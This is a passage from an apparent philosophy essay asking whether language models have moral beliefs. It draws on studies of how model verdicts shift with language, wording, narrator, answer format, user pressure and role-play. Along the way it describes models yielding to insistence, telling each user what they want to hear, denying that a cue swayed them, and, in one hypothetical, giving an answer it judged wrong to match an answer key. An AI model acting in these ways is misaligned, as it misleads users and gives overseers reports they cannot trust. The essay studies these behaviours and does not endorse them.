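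The models' highest flip rates ranged from 16% for GLM-4.6 to 37% for Ernie 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 19%. Changing the language of the reasoning moved the overall share of harsh verdicts by about 7 percentage points, roughly twice as much as changing the language of the story. But on the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes flipped individual verdicts about equally often, so the flips from changing the story's language must have cancelled each other out more. The models were usually more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, but they gave different moral considerations much the same relative weight in both languages. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so they didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, and some of the flips may be cases where two verdicts were almost equally likely.

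*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages and found that the ratings differed more when a story left the relevant facts about institutions ambiguous than when it stated them. If the same holds for the doctor's case, verdicts should vary less across languages when the prompt states what the patient had asked to know.

### New facts, arguments and pressure

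Some changes of verdict are reasonable responses to new information. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that nearly all of 22 models shifted their preferences when a dilemma included extra details of the kinds known to affect human judgment. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models saw the same dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. They made the same decision in both versions 73 to 97% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 84% of the time. Consequences can matter morally, so the 16% of its decisions that changed were not necessarily mistakes.

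Pressure that gives a model no good reason to change its answer is a better test of stability. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, on which of two groups of people they would save. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence saying that the user would prefer to save one of the groups, changed how often a model chose a group by an average of 15.0 percentage points. On a set of everyday dilemmas, the average change was 12.3 points.

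Blandfort and colleagues also reran every original prompt, and the rates drifted by only 1.1 points for the rescue choices and 2.5 for the everyday dilemmas. The cues therefore had a real effect, many times larger than the noise. (These drifts are much lower than the noise floor in the Reddit study partly because they compare rates over many runs, where random changes in opposite directions cancel out.)

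Of the statistically significant shifts in the rescue choices, 17.7% went against the cue. In a follow-up on two of the benchmarks, models that had shifted against a cue usually identified it correctly but denied that it had affected them. Reasoning weakened the influence of emotional appeals and of the user's preferences, but made the models more likely to copy the pattern in a set of example answers.

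When Wang and Koch gave a model a persuasive argument for a position within two points of its own on the seven-point scale, its average answer moved 30 to 50% of the way there. For positions at least four points away, it moved only 7 to 24% of the way. Wang and Koch also falsely told models that they had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o then favoured the false answer over its original one in 90% of trials. Newer models did so less often, with GPT-5.4 at 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max at 42%.

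Kim and Flanigan (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They told nine mostly older models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On moral questions, the models switched answers about 37% of the time, whether the hint pointed towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. But before any hint, they had answered these questions correctly only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The effect also varied widely between models. Under misleading hints, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its correct answers and GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%.

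*SPINE* (2026) found that when a user keeps pressing over many turns, models resist unethical requests more than false factual assumptions. It attributes the difference to training, which explicitly penalises endorsing stereotypes but doesn't similarly teach models to defend facts against a persistent user. That resistance may not extend to dilemmas for which developers haven't trained a particular answer.

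### Playing a character

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of playing a character from random variation between repeated runs. They told 15 models to play each of 100 characters and answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per character, at a low temperature.

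A model can answer almost identically each time it plays one character and still change its answers considerably when given another. When the character stayed the same, the average standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers was about 0.01 points, while Grok 4's was about 0.3. The standard deviation between characters was much more similar across the 15 models, ranging from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Changing the character therefore changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers at least 70 times as much as rerunning the prompt did, but Grok 4's only two to three times as much.

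Respondents to the questionnaire rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with general moral statements. Asking a model to play a character could therefore change its scores without reversing its verdict on a clear case such as the doctor's lie.

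## Whether changing answers defeat the ascription of moral beliefs

A sceptic can use these changes of verdict to argue that language models have no moral beliefs:

1. A system believes that an act was wrong only if its verdict on the act stays mostly the same when nothing relevant to the act changes.
2. A language model's moral verdicts often change when nothing relevant changes, for example when a researcher asks for the explanation before the verdict.
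3. So a language model does not believe its moral verdicts.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, describe and reject a more general version of this argument. On that version, genuine beliefs and intentions are fairly consistent and responsive to reality, but models' outputs are often neither, so models have no genuine beliefs or intentions. As an example, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it replied that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed in 1975 in about five hours. They then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it said no and explained why.

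The second premise is about moral verdicts in general, but the conclusion is meant to cover every one of them. Models change their verdicts much less in clear cases than in borderline ones. If a model condemns the doctor's lie in 99 versions of the story out of 100 and is evenly split on the waiver, the argument shows at most that it has no belief about the waiver. To reach the full conclusion, a sceptic has to add that the model isn't really judging in the clear cases either. Cappelen and Dever describe critics who reason this way about planning. After an early model produced workable plans for only 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, the critics concluded that models never plan, and that even when their plans are good, they are loosely recalling plans that people have written.

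### Random and systematic changes

For an interpretationist, the pattern of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose a model condemns the lie when a neutral narrator tells the story and excuses it when the doctor does. "It believes the lie was wrong" then predicts only half the answers, while "it sides with whoever is speaking" predicts them all, so the interpretationist prefers the second explanation. If the exceptions are rare and follow no pattern, no rival explanation predicts the answers better, and an interpretationist can still ascribe the belief to the model and treat the exceptions as noise.

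A dispositionalist asks whether the model's dispositions match the stereotype for the belief, and has no rival explanations to compare. A verdict that changes for no good reason fails the stability condition, whether or not the changes follow a pattern. But matching comes in degrees, so a model that fails badly on stability and does well on the other conditions is an in-between believer.

A representationalist can say that the model has a steady belief and expresses it unreliably. An internal state might mark the lie as wrong every time, while awkward labels or an unlucky first word change the answer. Researchers could test this by giving the model many versions of the story and reading the state in each. If the state stays the same while the verdict changes, the problem arises somewhere between the state and the output. If the state changes too, it fails the coherence criterion, which requires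 a belief-like state to survive rewording. Because a belief has to be used, even a steady state would not be enough if the model regularly reached its verdicts without using it.

### Philosophers' answers change too

People's moral verdicts also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read about cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. The participants rated acts in pairs of stories. In two of the stories, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone either diverts it onto a track where it kills one person or pushes a man in front of it to stop it. Participants who read about the push first tended to judge the diversion more harshly than those who read about the diversion first.

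The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also influenced whether they later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

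If any irrelevant influence on a verdict ruled out belief, these philosophers would have no beliefs about trolley cases. Some people might accept that, and a dispositionalist could well say that a philosopher is an in-between believer if her verdict depends on the order of the stories. But nobody would conclude that she has no moral beliefs, so the sceptic needs some way to distinguish her from the model.

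The results of the order studies are hard to compare directly with a model's flip rate. The studies compared groups of people who read the stories in different orders, so they show how far the average rating moved, not how many individuals would have reversed their verdicts. A flip rate measures how often a single model changes its own answer. Citing these studies as evidence that models are as steady as philosophers would therefore be a mistake.

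Trolley cases are also hard, which is why philosophers discuss them. Few philosophers would excuse the doctor's lie because they had just read about something worse. So the comparison with people supports ascribing moral beliefs to a model that changes its answer about the waiver, but not to one that changes its answer about the lie. People also usually remember what they said yesterday and can try to reconcile it with what they say today. A model that starts a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier answer, so it cannot detect the conflict.

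### A consistent core and strange errors

Chalmers considers the objection that models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip", and thinks that current models have a core large enough to support many quasi-beliefs. But he allows that models are too inconsistent on some subjects to have any, and his reply doesn't settle whether morality is one of them. On the evidence so far, the core probably includes verdicts on clear cases such as the doctor's lie, but not on cases where people disagree.

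Congdon thinks much of the core depends on the default setting, in which a helpful assistant talks to a user. If he steers a model into playing a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". He argues that anything a single prompt can invert is a prediction about the context and not a psychological state. He makes an exception for a few persistent preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare.

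Whether the villain's answers count against the assistant's beliefs depends on what the prompt did, and prompts can have quite different effects. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Google's Gemini a series of fictional identities, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it nearly always gave its real identity. But when they simply stated in the system prompt that the model was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to answer otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

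Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If a villain's opinions disappear on request, as the secret agent's identity did, they are not evidence against the assistant's moral beliefs. Opinions that remain after the request are more worrying, because either the prompt changed the model's moral beliefs or the model had none.

Cappelen and Dever consider three ways to strengthen the general argument from inconsistency. A critic might say that models make too many mistakes, that their mistakes are too wild, or that they fail at things that ought to be easy.

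- **Too many mistakes.** Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and give irrelevant answers, but they plainly have beliefs. Any threshold that excludes language models has to leave the children in.
- **Wild mistakes.** A wild answer is less damaging if there is an explanation for it. The question about the Channel assumes that someone has walked across. A model with a strong compulsion to answer whatever it is asked might invent a walker.
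- **Mistakes in easy cases.** Someone who gets one plus one wrong gives us more reason to doubt that she can add than someone who slips up on four-digit numbers. But what is easy depends on the system. People see a hollow mask as a face that bulges outwards, because human vision assumes that most objects are convex, and nobody infers that they can't see.

A nurse with a firm opinion about the lie wouldn't reverse it just because someone asked for her reasons first, so it seems strange that a model's verdict can change with the answer format. But a model produces its answer one token at a time, so its explanation can affect its verdict only if the explanation comes first. The difference is a little like that between a considered answer and a blurted one. This makes the flips less strange, but it doesn't show that either answer expresses a belief.

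Cappelen and Dever offer a way to decide how much to ascribe. They imagine bank robbers whose safecracker fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the robbers should credit him with that narrower ability and plan around it. If the drill slipped, they should still call him a safecracker, though a fallible one. We can treat a model the same way when it occasionally excuses the lie. If its lapses are scattered, "it believes the lie was wrong" is still the most useful description. If it excuses the lie whenever the doctor tells the story, we should ascribe something narrower.

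### Could the model just be unsure?

Someone who is unsure whether the doctor may keep silent after the waiver might answer differently on different days, and so might a model. But uncertainty alone does not make answers vary. If a model is 60% confident that the silence was wrong and always gives the verdict it has more confidence in, it will answer "wrong" every time. Its answers will split 60/40 only if it gives each verdict with a frequency that matches its confidence in that verdict.

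Pretraining encourages the second kind of behaviour, because a network predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 60% of the people who write about such cases condemn the silence, a network with no opinion of its own could produce a 60/40 split. A split might therefore reflect either the model's own uncertainty or disagreement among the people whose writing it learned from.

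Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024) examines researchers' attempts to measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, counting how often it gives the same answer, or reading the probabilities of its output tokens. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that these methods might not measure confidence even if models have it.

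*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* has since provided evidence about the first method. Smolin and Wilder repeated their predictions using only a model's stated probability to estimate its degree of belief. For the best models, this gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got from using all the other answers. Adding a second hidden number to their statistical model might have improved its predictions if some other attitude had also influenced the answers, but it brought no noticeable improvement. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

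Their experiment also suggests how a change of format could reverse a verdict without changing the model's confidence. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever its confidence exceeds some cut-off. On a bet that wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't, the break-even confidence is

t = 1 / (r + 1),

so a model that wants to maximise its expected points should accept a bet at two to one whenever its confidence is above 33%. The researchers also presented the same choice as an instruction to use a 33% cut-off and as a statement that one kind of error costs twice as much as the other. Two weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, behaved as if the cut-off depended on the presentation, and models often demanded more confidence before placing a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed much closer to the instructed cut-off in all three versions.

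Moral labels may work similarly. A model that is 65% confident that the silence was wrong might call the doctor "at fault" but use a harsher label only if it were at least 80% confident. If this explanation is right, tests should show that a harsher label makes verdicts more lenient and never stricter, that the flips occur in borderline cases, and that the model still ranks the cases in the same order. Wang and Koch found that rankings stayed nearly the same when they reworded their dilemmas, which fits this explanation, though they weren't testing labels.

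On this reply, the sceptic is still partly right, because someone who is 60% confident that the silence was wrong has not made up her mind and doesn't believe it outright. The same is true of a model. Middling confidence explains why a model with moral beliefs might change its answer about the waiver, but the model still has no outright belief about the waiver. Middling confidence also can't explain why a model would excuse an obvious wrong.

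### Fragmented belief

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis thought that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, each consistent and each guiding him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

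In "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience" (2022), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose that the information a person can use depends on what she is trying to do. Most people can't name an English word that ends in "mt", but can say at once that "dreamt" is one. Language models have shown similar gaps. Cappelen and Dever cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the reverse questions, like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

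A model might therefore have one moral belief that it uses when a stranger describes the doctor's lie and an opposite belief that it uses when the doctor confesses. This differs from saying that the model is an in-between believer, because it ascribes two definite beliefs and specifies when each is active. But it is too easy to invent a new fragment for every awkward answer. To justify ascribing two beliefs, researchers should find three things:

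- **Steadiness within each context.** When the doctor tells the story, the model excuses her nearly every time, including when they rerun the prompt or reword it.
- **Consequences within each context.** Having excused her, it also says that the hospital owes the patient no apology.
- **Repair.** When they show it both verdicts together, it notices the conflict, gives one of them up, and can say why.

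Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the first of these on the moral questionnaire, where its answers were steady for each character it played. ChatGPT's answers about the Channel count against it on the third test. It made the two contradictory claims a few lines apart in the same conversation and did not point out the conflict.

Fragmentation suits a representationalist best, because she can look for two stored states and find out which prompts activate each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain Juliet's attitudes to race this way. An interpretationist can also accept fragments if they predict the answers better than a single belief or a simple rule about pleasing the narrator. But a model with two opposite beliefs about the same lie isn't much better for a user than a model with none.

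### Which entity has the belief?

The argument from inconsistency works only if the same believer gave both verdicts. If the believer is a character that exists in only one conversation, then opposite verdicts in two conversations come from two believers who disagree, and neither has changed its mind.

In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, Chalmers defines the entity we talk to in terms of a conversation's thread of memory. Congdon quotes this definition and gives the reasons for it. A model's weights aren't the speaker, because they are only numbers until a machine uses them. The machine isn't the speaker either, because one machine serves many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. A company can also switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace the speaker. That leaves the *thread*, a series of processing steps, each of which receives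 the record of the conversation so far from the step before.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anyone persists through such a conversation. Keeling and Street quote his 2025 manuscript, in which he points out that one reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, with only the text to connect them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his analogy with British doctors. Patients used to see the same doctor every time and now often see a different one. If a doctor wrote full transcripts for her successor, nobody would say this made them the same person.

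Keeling and Street reply that one doctor's memories and temperament differ from another's, while two running copies of a model are exact duplicates. Their more basic objection is that the character is a pattern in the conversation, while Birch looks for it inside the machinery. They compare it to the magician in the film *The Prestige*, whom twin brothers take turns playing. The character can continue as long as whoever is playing him keeps up his attitudes and remembers what he did. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* borrows another comparison, Chalmers's online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single computer contains it.

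Birch allows that each copy of the model might reconstruct suitable beliefs from the conversation so far. He thinks this gives too little continuity for personal identity, partly because chance affects what the model writes at each step. But belief may need less continuity than personal identity does. If every step reconstructs the view that the doctor's lie was wrong and uses it in the same way, an interpretationist can ascribe that belief to the character, even if the character is not a persisting person.

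Keeling and Street also distinguish gradual from sudden changes in a character. If each new attitude grows out of earlier ones, the character remains the same, much as a child becomes an adult. But a prompt designed to break a model's safeguards can change everything at once, and they suggest that a new character may then have replaced the old one. On this view, Congdon's villain doesn't show that the assistant's beliefs are unstable, because the villain is a different character that has replaced the assistant.

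One experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* helps to measure how much of a belief comes from the model and how much from the conversation. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case several times, and were asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still usually helped to predict answers that followed another. So the speakers in two conversations with the same model tend to share beliefs, but some of what each speaker believes forms during the conversation, partly by chance.

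If believers last only as long as conversations, it is almost impossible for a model to be inconsistent between conversations, whatever it says. A patient might ask about the waiver on Monday and hear that the doctor's silence was wrong, and the doctor might ask on Tuesday and hear that it wasn't. Each would have talked to a sincere believer, but neither could have known beforehand what that believer would think.

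That is little help to someone who wants a dependable adviser. People accept seeing a different doctor each time because they expect all the doctors to know roughly the same medicine. A hospital that uses a model for ethical advice also needs to know that the character in one conversation will agree with the character in the next. This agreement depends on the model and its training, and researchers can measure it without deciding which entity has the beliefs.

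### A steady aim behind changing answers

Goldstein and Levinstein look for stability in a model's goals. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal, and their answer is tentative. Suppose a model's goal is to please whoever is asking. It tells the tired doctor that her lie was understandable and the patient's daughter that it was inexcusable. The verdicts conflict, but the model has the same goal throughout and has beliefs about what each user wants.

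This answers the general argument that inconsistent outputs show that a model has no beliefs at all, but only by giving up the claim that it has moral beliefs. This is again the approval explanation, in which an interpreter can predict what the model will tell the daughter by knowing only what the model believes she wants to hear.

The evidence for this goal is mixed, since models in the Reddit study were slightly harsher on narrators who insisted on their innocence. The models might have a subtler goal, such as pleasing raters who dislike excuses, but that would be hard to confirm. Smith and colleagues point out that we can work out what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are often guessing at both its beliefs and its goals.

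However, a belief can persist even when a goal overrides it. Suppose a model in training is answering a chemistry question. It concludes in its written reasoning that the answer is B but that the answer key probably has C, so it gives C to get the mark.

The model's reasoning includes a view about which answer is right, but its final answer goes against that view, so someone who read only the answer would ascribe the wrong belief to the model. A representationalist would call the view a belief that the model has but doesn't express in its answer. An interpretationist could agree, because the beliefs they ascribe have to explain the reasoning as well as the answer. The reasoning still calls for some caution as evidence of belief, since training has shaped that text too.

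Researchers could look for the same thing in moral cases. If a model's reasoning includes the statement that the lie was wrong, but the model then reassures the doctor, it may be hiding a moral belief to be kind. If the reasoning is only about what the doctor would like to hear, nothing suggests a moral belief behind the verdict.

### Changing one's mind for a reason

The sceptic's first premise allows a verdict to change when something relevant changes. In "If You Can't Change Your Mind, You Can't Believe It" (2020), Grace Helton defends a stronger claim, that a state is a belief only if the believer is *able* to revise it in response to evidence against it. She argues, roughly, that people ought to revise their beliefs when they have strong evidence against them, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. Someone who is too proud or too tired to use this ability can still have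 the belief, as long as she could revise it.

If Helton is right, a flip rate of zero would be a bad sign for some kinds of change. A model that condemned the lie whatever anyone told it, even after learning that the scan had belonged to another patient and the woman was in fact healthy, would be reciting a rule. What counts in favour of belief is that the verdict responds to good reasons more than to other influences. One could measure this as

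R = P(verdict changes | good argument) − P(verdict changes | bad argument pressed equally hard).

If a model changed its verdict in 70% of conversations after a good argument and in 10% after a bad one, R, the difference between the two rates, would be 0.6. If the rates were 40% and 38%, R would be 0.02, and the model would be responding to insistence. The models Kim and Flanigan tested, which were mostly older, came close to the second pattern, though the hints they received contained no arguments. A fair test would also need people to agree beforehand on which arguments are good, which is easiest when the argument corrects a factual error.

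A low R would mean only that researchers had not yet found evidence that the model can revise its verdict. The model might still have that ability, since its system prompt might have included an instruction to hold firm.

Helton's condition also bears on which entity has the belief. When a user persuades a model that the waiver covers the doctor's silence, the change lasts for that conversation, and the next one starts from the old verdict. The character in the conversation can revise its view, but the model's weights ordinarily stay fixed until developers train it again. So the short-lived character best meets Helton's condition, while a hospital needs to rely on the model, which can't revise its view while it is in use.

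Only one of the six kinds of change, an added argument, normally gives a model a reason to revise its verdict. A change of narrator sometimes does too. For example, a doctor describing her own conduct may leave things out, so a model may reasonably give her account less weight than a neutral witness's. The table shows how each kind of change affects the case for a moral belief.

| What changes | Interpretationism | Dispositionalism | Representationalism |
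|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt again | Rare changes are noise, and frequent ones leave at most a degree of confidence to ascribe | Frequent changes fail the stability condition | The random choice of tokens may hide a steady state |
| Surface wording | Counts against belief if a simple cue, such as a keyword, predicts the verdicts better | Fails the stability condition, and nothing excuses it | Counts against belief if the internal state changes too |
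| Narrative perspective | Counts against belief if "it sides with the narrator" predicts the verdicts better | Suggests in-between belief, unless the new narrator is a less reliable witness | May reveal two fragments, each with its own state |
| Answer format | May show only that the model wants more confidence before using a harsher label | Does little harm in borderline cases but counts against belief in clear ones | The state may stay the same while the format distorts the answer |
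| Added argument or pressure | Changing for a good argument supports belief, and giving in to pressure supports the approval explanation | A good argument is a legitimate reason to change, but mere insistence is not | A good argument should change the state, while pressure may change only the output |
| A character to play | The character may be a separate believer or only a performance | The role excuses the change if the model drops the verdict when the role ends | Depends on whether the assistant's own state survives during the role |

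## Whether a moral expert needs to believe its verdicts

A hospital can measure how consistent a model's verdicts are, and how often ethicists agree with them, without deciding whether the model believes them. If the results were good enough, the staff might start calling the model an expert in medical ethics. A sceptic would object that expertise requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and a language model believes nothing. The main theories of belief give some reason to doubt that models believe nothing, at least in clear cases such as the doctor's lie. It is also doubtful that an expert must believe what she says, so the hospital may not have to settle whether the model has beliefs.

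### Experts as people with true beliefs

Goldman defines expertise by true beliefs partly to separate being an expert from having a reputation as one. On his definition, a charlatan is not an expert even if everyone trusts him. A doctor who lies to all her patients is still an expert on their diseases, because her own beliefs are true.

Suppose we replace "belief" with "verdict" in Goldman's definition. An expert would then be someone whose verdicts on a subject are more often true than almost everyone else's, and who can give true verdicts on new questions. This version wrongly excludes the lying doctor, because her verdicts are false. It also counts an actor as an expert if a specialist feeds him the answers through an earpiece. We can fix both problems by counting only verdicts that someone reaches by her own abilities and gives when she is trying to be right. The repaired version and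 Goldman's would agree about practically every human being. They would disagree only about something that aims at right answers, reaches them by itself and doesn't believe them. Goldman was writing about people, so he didn't need to consider such a thing.

His definition also requires an expert to do better than the vast majority of people, which has nothing to do with belief. *What Do Experts Know* objects that even this is too weak, since anyone who has taken a college chemistry class knows more chemistry than most people, but few of them are experts. Nearly everyone already knows that the doctor's lie was wrong, so verdicts like that one, which a model most plausibly believes, can't make it an expert. It would have to do better than most people on questions such as how much the patient's waiver covers, where its verdicts are least steady.

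Goldman later described expertise as the capacity to help lay people. Critics such as Michel Croce reply that some experts can't teach, and that a largely incompetent person can still pass on a few truths. A chatbot that helps people with moral problems might likewise be useful without being an expert.

Moral expertise may be more like a skill, and Goldman admits that the line between intellectual experts and skilled performers isn't sharp. Skilled people can be wrong about how they do what they do, but that doesn't show that experts can do without beliefs about their subject. A fielder may catch every ball by a method she would deny using, but she still believes that the ball is coming towards her. Brownstein and Michaelson (2016), in *Doing without believing*, discuss cases of this kind, in which people seem to know how to do something but don't believe that their way of doing it is a way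 to do it. An ethicist could be similarly mistaken about how she spots a deception, but she would still believe that it was a deception.

### Knowing without believing

Radford's quiz case, in which someone gives the right date while thinking he is guessing, led to decades of disagreement about what people would naturally say about it. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed people about a version of the case. Kate has studied hard for a history exam, but she panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes the correct date, 1603, thinking she is guessing. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, while only 37% of another 30 said yes when asked whether she believed it.

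They found the same pattern in four other stories. In one, a driver has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly heads for it anyway. In another, a husband can't admit that his wife is having an affair. Across all five stories, 77% of people said the character knew the fact in question, and 41% said the character believed it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) added four more studies and concluded that philosophers should stop assuming by default that knowledge requires belief.

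Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with an idea from Ryle, that knowing something is a capacity to get it right, while believing it is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler can know how to keep six balls in the air even if most of her attempts fail. Kate has the date stored and can use it, but for a minute she lacks most of the tendencies of someone who believes it.

On this account, inconsistency is less damaging to knowledge than to belief. A model that rates the doctor's lie as wrong in one answer format and acceptable in another lacks the tendency required for belief, but it might still have the capacity required for knowledge, if its right answers come from learning rather than luck. Even so, an expert has to be reliably right, and knowledge that appears only in some formats is not much use to a patient.

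Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate believes the date all along. The information is in her memory and guides what she writes, even though she isn't consciously endorsing it. Her panic masks the belief, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. Rose and Schaffer repeated the survey, asking each person both questions, and 18 of 35 said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. Then they asked whether she still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", even if she couldn't access it. Only 9 of 46 people said she knew the date without believing it, and 61% said she both knew and believed it.

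The added phrase comes close to Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's description of knowledge, so people who thought Kate knew could hardly have denied that it applied to her. Rose and Schaffer acknowledge that this wording may have given "believe" a new meaning. In another version they used "believe" without the added phrase and included a second student, who had studied just as hard but was asleep during the exam. They asked what he believed before asking about Kate, to get people thinking of the kind of belief one can have while asleep. This time 47% ascribed both knowledge and belief to her, and 10 of 53 ascribed knowledge alone. This is better evidence that people use "believe" in more than one sense.

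If Rose and Schaffer are right, knowledge requires belief only in a fairly undemanding sense, as stored information that someone can draw on. Large models seem to have something like that, since researchers can find states in them that track truth and can change a model's answers by altering those states. So this reply saves the sceptic's second premise but makes the third harder to defend. If the sceptic instead means belief in a richer sense that includes steady conduct or feeling, models are less likely to have it, but the surveys suggest that knowledge doesn't require it.

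To rescue the argument, the sceptic needs one sense of "belief" that makes both premises true. One candidate is Rose and Schaffer's description of stored belief as information available for conscious endorsement. A system without consciousness could have no such beliefs. But the argument then depends entirely on consciousness, and the sceptic would have to explain why expertise in tax law or the strength of bridges requires consciousness.

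Like Radford's Albert, though, the people in these stories are ordinary believers hindered by something such as panic, distraction or fear. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that nobody can have the capacity without at least a little of the tendency.

### Authority without belief

Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, in *Learning from Words* (2008), is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who believes on faith that evolution never happened. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that they come to know this from her, even though she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. In Lackey's view, pupils need a speaker's statements to be reliable, whatever the speaker believes.

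Stella's authority, however, comes from the biologists who did the research, most of whom believe the result. If a pupil asks something the textbook doesn't cover, she can only guess what a biologist would say.

A language model answers moral questions that the people it learned from never considered, though a sceptic might think of it as a Stella who has read much more and passes on moral views that other people held. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes a much older program, MedEthEx, that could also answer new questions on a small scale, after learning from one medical ethicist. For each case, she rated the options by four duties, such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which option was right. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all her judgments and used it to predict what she would advise in new cases. Its expertise was still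 hers, so if she was wrong about waivers, it would repeat her mistake in cases she had never seen.

Doctors learn from others and still have expertise of their own, so learning from others can't be enough to make expertise borrowed. Whether expertise is someone's own depends on why they get new cases right. MedEthEx is right about a new case only if its trainer would have been. A language model has no single trainer to approximate, because it has learned from millions of people who disagree with one another, but it may still be predicting what most of them would say. Its expertise would be its own if it were right where most people would be wrong, and for reasons that survive criticism. This will be harder to show in ethics than in chess, because people would have to accept that the model was right and they were wrong.

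Lackey has another example in which the expertise clearly belongs to the speaker. In "Norms of Assertion" (2007), Sebastian is a paediatrician who has done extensive research on vaccines. When his small daughter develops autism soon after a vaccination, grief makes him stop believing that the two are unconnected. He realises that grief is probably causing his doubts, so when a patient's parents ask him, he tells them that there is no connection, because that is what the evidence shows. Sebastian could still read a new vaccine trial and find its flaws, so it would be odd to say that he stopped being an expert when he stopped believing his own conclusion.

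So an expert need not believe a particular verdict. But Sebastian has other beliefs that make up for the missing one, about the trials, statistics and his own state of mind, and Stella believes that the evidence favours evolution. A model with no beliefs at all would not be in Sebastian's position, but a model might be if it had beliefs about the doctor, the patient and the reasons for honesty, and lacked only the belief that the lie was wrong.

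The example is also hard to carry over to ethics. Sebastian can think the evidence shows no connection and still doubt that conclusion. But someone who thinks the moral reasons, taken together, count against the lie seems already to think it was wrong. We can perhaps imagine an ethicist who has lost her faith in morality and still reasons well about it, but seeing the reasons is closer to believing the conclusion in ethics than in medicine.

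People more often work without belief by accepting a claim, as a barrister does when she reasons from the premise that her client is innocent. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and argues that people therefore can't choose what they believe, though they can choose what they accept. Suppose a hospital's ethics adviser privately feels that kind lies do no harm. She can still accept a rule against them on her profession's authority and use her own skill to apply it to difficult cases.

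On some views, including Cohen's, acceptance can replace belief in the definition of knowledge. The sceptic would then need to show that a model accepts nothing, which seems less plausible than the claim that it believes nothing. If a hospital uses a system prompt to instruct an agent never to deceive patients, the agent does use that instruction as a premise. But acceptance in Cohen's sense is something a person chooses, and here the hospital chose the premise. The hospital could also delete the instruction tomorrow, so anyone who relied on that premise would be relying on whoever writes the system prompt.

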